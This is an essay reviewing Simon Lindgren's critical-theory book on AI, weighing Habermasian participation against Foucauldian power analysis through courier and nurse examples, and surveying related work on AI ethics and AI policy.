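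Althusser's pedestrian hears the policeman shout and turns round, but nobody tells people about much of what AI systems do to them. A woman whose insurer puts her in a high-risk category cannot accept or reject that description if she doesn't know it exists. Foucault's prison files are a better model for her case, since they affect how the staff treat an inmate whether or not he has read them.

In a *Handbook* chapter that Rudolph summarises, Ana Pop Stefanija reports trying to find out how companies had described her. She obtained some of the data they held, but found almost no way to learn how it would affect her or to do anything about it. Her research suggests that telling people about their data is necessary but far from sufficient to give them any control.

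### What would Habermas's test require?

Lindgren's remedy comes from Jürgen Habermas, the best-known member of the Frankfurt School's second generation. According to Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects accepts it, or could accept it, as a participant in a discussion about what people ought to do. Lindgren applies this to AI and concludes that the moral basis of algorithmic systems must lie in "the practical participation of those that are affected" (p. 159, quoted by Christensen).

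Lindgren's version is stricter because it asks for actual participation. Habermas's "or could" allows a philosopher, or a company's ethics team, to imagine the discussion and report that everybody would have agreed. The test applies to norms, so under Lindgren's version people would have to debate what a system is for and how it may treat them, but not every line of code.

Suppose a delivery platform has a rule that it may drop any courier whose rating falls below 4.6, without a hearing. To test the rule, the company would first have to tell the couriers that it exists. Many people aren't told even this much. In 2021 Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp, whom Peter Bloom quotes in the *Handbook*, complained about regulation that had no general requirement to inform people whom an algorithm assesses.

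The couriers would also have to understand the rule. Another *Handbook* chapter, again summarised by Rudolph, lists three obstacles: the systems are complicated, companies and governments keep them secret, and most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them. An independent expert who answers to the couriers could help with the complexity and the lack of technical knowledge, but only the company or a legislature can end the secrecy.

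They would then need a real discussion. *Bioethics and artificial intelligence* (2023) lists some conditions for democratic deliberation, including a diversity of views, room for reasonable dissent and a clear distinction between data and values. Data can show whether couriers with low ratings get more complaints, but not whether they should lose their income without a hearing, which is a question of values. The paper adds that algorithms which keep showing people what they already believe make such discussions harder, so AI can damage the process that is supposed to control it.

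A courier who can lose her work at short notice is also unlikely to speak freely to the company. She would need protection from dismissal, paid time to take part and probably a union. Most importantly, the company would have to drop the rule if the couriers had good reasons to reject it; otherwise it would only be consulting them. Even the Te Hiku project shows only part of what is needed, since recording one's voice for a shared purpose is different from deciding a system's rules.

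The test is much harder to apply to a general chatbot. The people affected include users in many countries, the workers who label the data and the communities near the mines and data centres. Waelen and van Wynsberghe complain that AI ethics has mostly left out everyone but the users. Everyone affected could not take part in one discussion, so somebody would have to choose representatives, for example by drawing lots. The representatives could say only what the others would probably accept, which brings back the "or could" that Lindgren's demand for participation seemed to rule out.

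Shareholders are affected too, and they may refuse any rule that costs them money. If every refusal counts, they can block reform as easily as the couriers can block the company. Habermas answers that participants must give reasons others could accept, and a courier has little reason to accept a lower dividend as an objection. But even if the shareholders lose the argument, they can keep the existing rule unless a law or a strike forces them to change it.

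## How have reviewers and other scholars responded?

Lindgren's use of Habermas also troubled Ove Christensen, who reviewed the book on a Danish blog in December 2023. Few other published judgements of the book were found. A search of sociology and media studies journals found no reviews, though some may exist. Jürgen Rudolph's long and enthusiastic review is of the *Handbook*, not this book.

The warmest praise comes from two endorsements in the publisher's marketing, which the bookseller Abbey's reprints. Ruha Benjamin, who wrote *Race After Technology*, calls the book a "powerfully curated discussion" and "essential reading". Frank Pasquale of Cornell University writes that it "surveys and re-contextualizes" important critical work on AI and is accessible to a wide audience. Publishers print only favourable endorsements, so the praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. But the words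 "curated" and "surveys" both suggest that Lindgren's main achievement is to bring other people's work together. Pasquale also credits him with showing that AI requires us to revise and extend the philosophy of technology, but doesn't say which parts need revising.

Rosalie Waelen reviewed the book for *AI & Society* in 2025. The University of Bonn's *Dr Rosalie Waelen* (2025) also lists her chapter in Lindgren's *Handbook*, so he had been her editor before she reviewed his book. That chapter, *A critical approach to AI ethics* (2023), makes much the same comparison between AI ethics and critical theory as her 2022 article.

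Waelen has since complained that ethics gets too much attention. In *Existentialists wanted* (2026), she writes that other researchers seem to find philosophical work on AI relevant only when it helps with ethical and social problems. Lindgren has a similar complaint about social analysis, but he wants more attention to power, while she wants more attention to the rest of philosophy.

Christensen's *Algorithmic capitalism* is mostly favourable. It calls Lindgren's work "a very good book", well written and accessible, and commends Lindgren for looking at technology in many contexts instead of simply calling it good or bad. Christensen also accepts the main argument that demanding ethical AI isn't enough, because even a coffee machine or a fountain pen comes with a web of economic and social relations. Christensen has two objections to the way Lindgren combines theories, and calls them blemishes,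 though they are more serious than that word suggests.

### Can Lindgren use both Foucault and Habermas?

Lindgren's diagnosis relies heavily on Foucault and his remedy on Habermas. Christensen objects that the two do not fit together. Habermas inherited from Kant a confidence that people can work out what is right by reasoning, and he strongly criticised the post-structuralists for giving it up. For Foucault, a society's discourse determines what counts as a good reason. The word "discourse" also changes meaning between Lindgren's diagnosis and his remedy, and Christensen thinks Lindgren should have pointed out the contradiction.

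Suppose a hospital uses software that scores nurses by how many patients they see per hour. After ten years, most of the nurses believe that a good nurse is a fast one. The hospital then asks them to discuss whether to keep the software. Nobody threatens them, they have all the information they want, and they vote to keep it. As far as the nurses are concerned, the scoring rule has passed Habermas's test. But anyone who accepts Lindgren's account of how technology shapes people would suspect that the software had helped shape the beliefs behind their vote.

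If Lindgren trusts the vote, he has to play down that part of his own account. If he dismisses the vote, participation no longer settles the matter, and someone else, presumably a theorist, has to decide what the nurses would have wanted.

Christensen overstates the conflict in two ways. He describes Habermas as believing that reasonable conversation leads to a shared truth, but the principle Lindgren quotes only sets a condition for calling a norm valid, and people may never meet it. Christensen also thinks discourse ethics breaks with both the original critical theory and post-structuralism. But Horkheimer's 1937 essay depended on the idea that people could organise society more rationally, so on this point Habermas is closer to Horkheimer than Foucault is.

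The nearest thing to a reply from Lindgren is his preference for a loose and plural kind of critical theory. The announcement of his May 2023 lecture on the book describes it as drawing on "both old and new social theories". In May 2025 he led a seminar at Umeå University on critical theory, "broadly understood", as common ground for researchers from different disciplines. The organisers hoped that a shared theoretical orientation would help people design research together across their differences, without standardising the disciplines.

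This is sensible advice for a research team, which can use Foucault to study how a hospital came to measure speed and Habermas to plan a public consultation. But it doesn't resolve the nurses' case, where the two theories lead to different answers to the same question.

A defender of Lindgren could do better by using Foucault's kind of analysis to improve the discussion that Habermas requires. Before voting, the nurses would find out who chose patients per hour as the measure and what the hospital gained from it. They would hear from colleagues who had resigned over it and work for a few months on a ward without the software. If they still wanted to keep it, their approval would be much better evidence that the rule was acceptable.

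To make this reply, Lindgren would have to hold that the second vote is better than the first. He would then need a way to tell a more distorted discussion from a less distorted one, and could not treat all reasoning as equally a product of power. Foucault himself may not have held that view. In a 1984 interview he called communication without any effects of power a utopia, but he still wanted people to live with as little domination as possible. That is probably enough common ground for Lindgren, but he would still have to argue for the combination, and Christensen found no such argument in the book.

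### Does it matter that "ideology" has two meanings?

Christensen's second objection, made a little tentatively ("as far as I can judge"), is that Lindgren never presents his two meanings of "ideology", shared values and false consciousness, as conflicting. Using a word in two senses causes problems when a writer establishes a claim in one sense and then draws a conclusion that needs the other, but it does no harm if readers can always tell which sense applies.

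Waelen and van Wynsberghe, who take their account of ideology partly from Lindgren, come close to doing this. They write that AI is ideological, and explain that cultural, political and economic agendas shape it. This is true, but it is not specific to AI, since such agendas also shape bicycles and public libraries. They then discuss a claim by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, that AI could help reduce the digital divide and bring decent work to people in the AI industry. Following the philosopher Paul Schütze, they call such techno-solutionism an expression of AI ideology and conclude that it cannot lead away from that ideology. They compare solving AI's problems with more AI to fighting fire with fire.

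That conclusion follows only if "ideology" means something defective. If it means only that somebody's values shaped the ILO's proposal, the proposal might still work. Suppose a programmer builds an AI tool that helps data workers compare pay rates and avoid clients who cheat them. Knowing that the programmer admires technology doesn't tell us whether the tool raises their pay. We would need a field study to find out. Lindgren isn't responsible for how other people use his concepts, but this slip would have been easier to avoid if he had stated clearly which meaning he intended.

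His own concept of reification could connect the two meanings. The hospital's managers value speed, and a value can't be false in the way a factual belief can. But if the staff come to think that nobody could run a hospital any other way, that belief is false, and it protects the people who chose the measure. On this reading, shared values become ideology in the Marxist sense when people forget that somebody chose them. A critic can show that there was a choice by pointing to a hospital that works differently, without claiming a general ability to see through other people's delusions.

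Christensen does not consider this possibility. It requires Lindgren to give up less than the reply about Habermas does, because he could keep both meanings if he made clear each time whether he was describing values or exposing a false belief about them.

### Use in later research

Waelen and van Wynsberghe use Lindgren's ideas within ethics. They adopt an argument that van Wynsberghe made earlier with Larissa Bolte, that AI ethics is entering a "third wave". In the second wave, ethicists wrote principles and design guidelines for particular applications, an approach that Bolte and van Wynsberghe call "isolationist". Third-wave ethicists also study the infrastructure behind the applications, which for Waelen and van Wynsberghe includes the people who mine the minerals and label the data. Their argument is close to Lindgren's complaint about "AI first" analysis, but they regard the change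 as progress in ethics. If the change continues, ethicists may accept most of his criticism without accepting that critical theory should replace their work.

Ericson, Carli and colleagues draw more radical political conclusions in *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025). They cite Lindgren's book once, for the objection that AI governance perpetuates uncritical techno-solutionism. They observe that policymakers usually say governance should secure the benefits of AI while keeping the risks acceptable. Governments rarely forbid a use outright, and often add exceptions when they do, so policy leaves open how society should adopt AI but seldom whether it should.

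Ericson and colleagues attribute the fact that so many governments make the same assumption to neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets work best when the state interferes little. They say the law on AI is written for an imaginary person who is rational and self-sufficient and can defend her own rights. EU data protection law, for example, relies heavily on consent. Under the law, a woman who clicks "I agree" has protected herself, although she cannot realistically know what the company will do with her data. Her consent may also help the company profile her neighbours, who never agreed. The EU's AI Act likewise considers harm mainly to individuals, and treats people who do not fit the model as vulnerable exceptions.

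Ericson and colleagues think this arrangement suits large companies, which lobby to keep it. They conclude that AI policy has to confront capitalist interests openly, and they propose measures of several kinds:

- People affected by a system, such as workers whom software manages or patients whom it sorts, should have the right to contest it and to halt it if it is harmful. Unions should bargain over AI.
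- Regulators should be able to suspend a system, order its redesign or exclude a company from public contracts, because large firms can treat fines as a minor cost.
- Governments should fund public computing power, data pools that communities control, and independent AI laboratories modelled on public broadcasters. Te Hiku's Māori language project is one of the paper's examples.
- Legislators should limit lobbying and the movement of staff between government and industry.

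The right to halt a system fills a gap in Lindgren's remedy, because companies could not ignore that right as easily as they can ignore a consultation.

Ericson and colleagues base their case for state planning on a comparison of two imaginary countries. State A responds to a shortage of health workers by giving more and more of their tasks to AI. When the system makes mistakes, only richer patients can pay for a second opinion. State B doesn't promote AI in health care, but it doesn't address the shortage either, so companies start selling products that they claim will fill the gap. Both governments have influenced what gets built, and Ericson and colleagues infer that a state cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing.

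The paper is weak evidence that Lindgren's book has influenced people outside his own circle. Petter Ericson, Rachele Carli and Virginia Dignum, who wrote it with Jason Tucker of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, all work in Umeå's computing department. Ericson had worked with Lindgren on the study of class in AI research, and Dignum had co-written with him the *Handbook* chapter on solutionism, which the paper also cites.

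Some of the proposals are less radical than they sound. Ericson and colleagues themselves say that such policies are common in other areas, and that Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes also wanted the state to restrain business. A liberal who believes in competitive markets could support public computing and limits on lobbying. Ericson and colleagues' advice that regulators should be sceptical of capital, "even antagonistic", is more distinctive, but they don't say what a regulator should do in a particular case.

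The argument about fines also needs more support. For the practices it prohibits, the AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €7 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. Few companies would consider that minor, so whether fines work depends largely on how willing regulators are to impose large ones. The Act also already includes some non-monetary measures, such as a register of high-risk systems and powers to take dangerous ones off the market.

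The link between solutionism and capitalism is the most doubtful step. Ericson and colleagues cite James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* for their account of how officials force the world into tidy categories. Scott's cases include Soviet collective farms, whose planners had great faith in technical solutions even though they weren't seeking profit for shareholders. Profit may explain why solutionism is so strong in the AI industry today, but removing the profit motive would not necessarily remove solutionism.

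State power can also be part of the problem. The paper criticises the AI Act for exempting police, migration and security authorities from some of its limits, and those exemptions mainly serve governments. Ericson and colleagues warn that public money for predictive policing builds authoritarian practices into AI, and they want democratic oversight of public investment. A migrant flagged by a border agency's software would need the same right to contest and halt the system as a courier has against a delivery platform, but she would have to use it against the state that is supposed to guarantee it.
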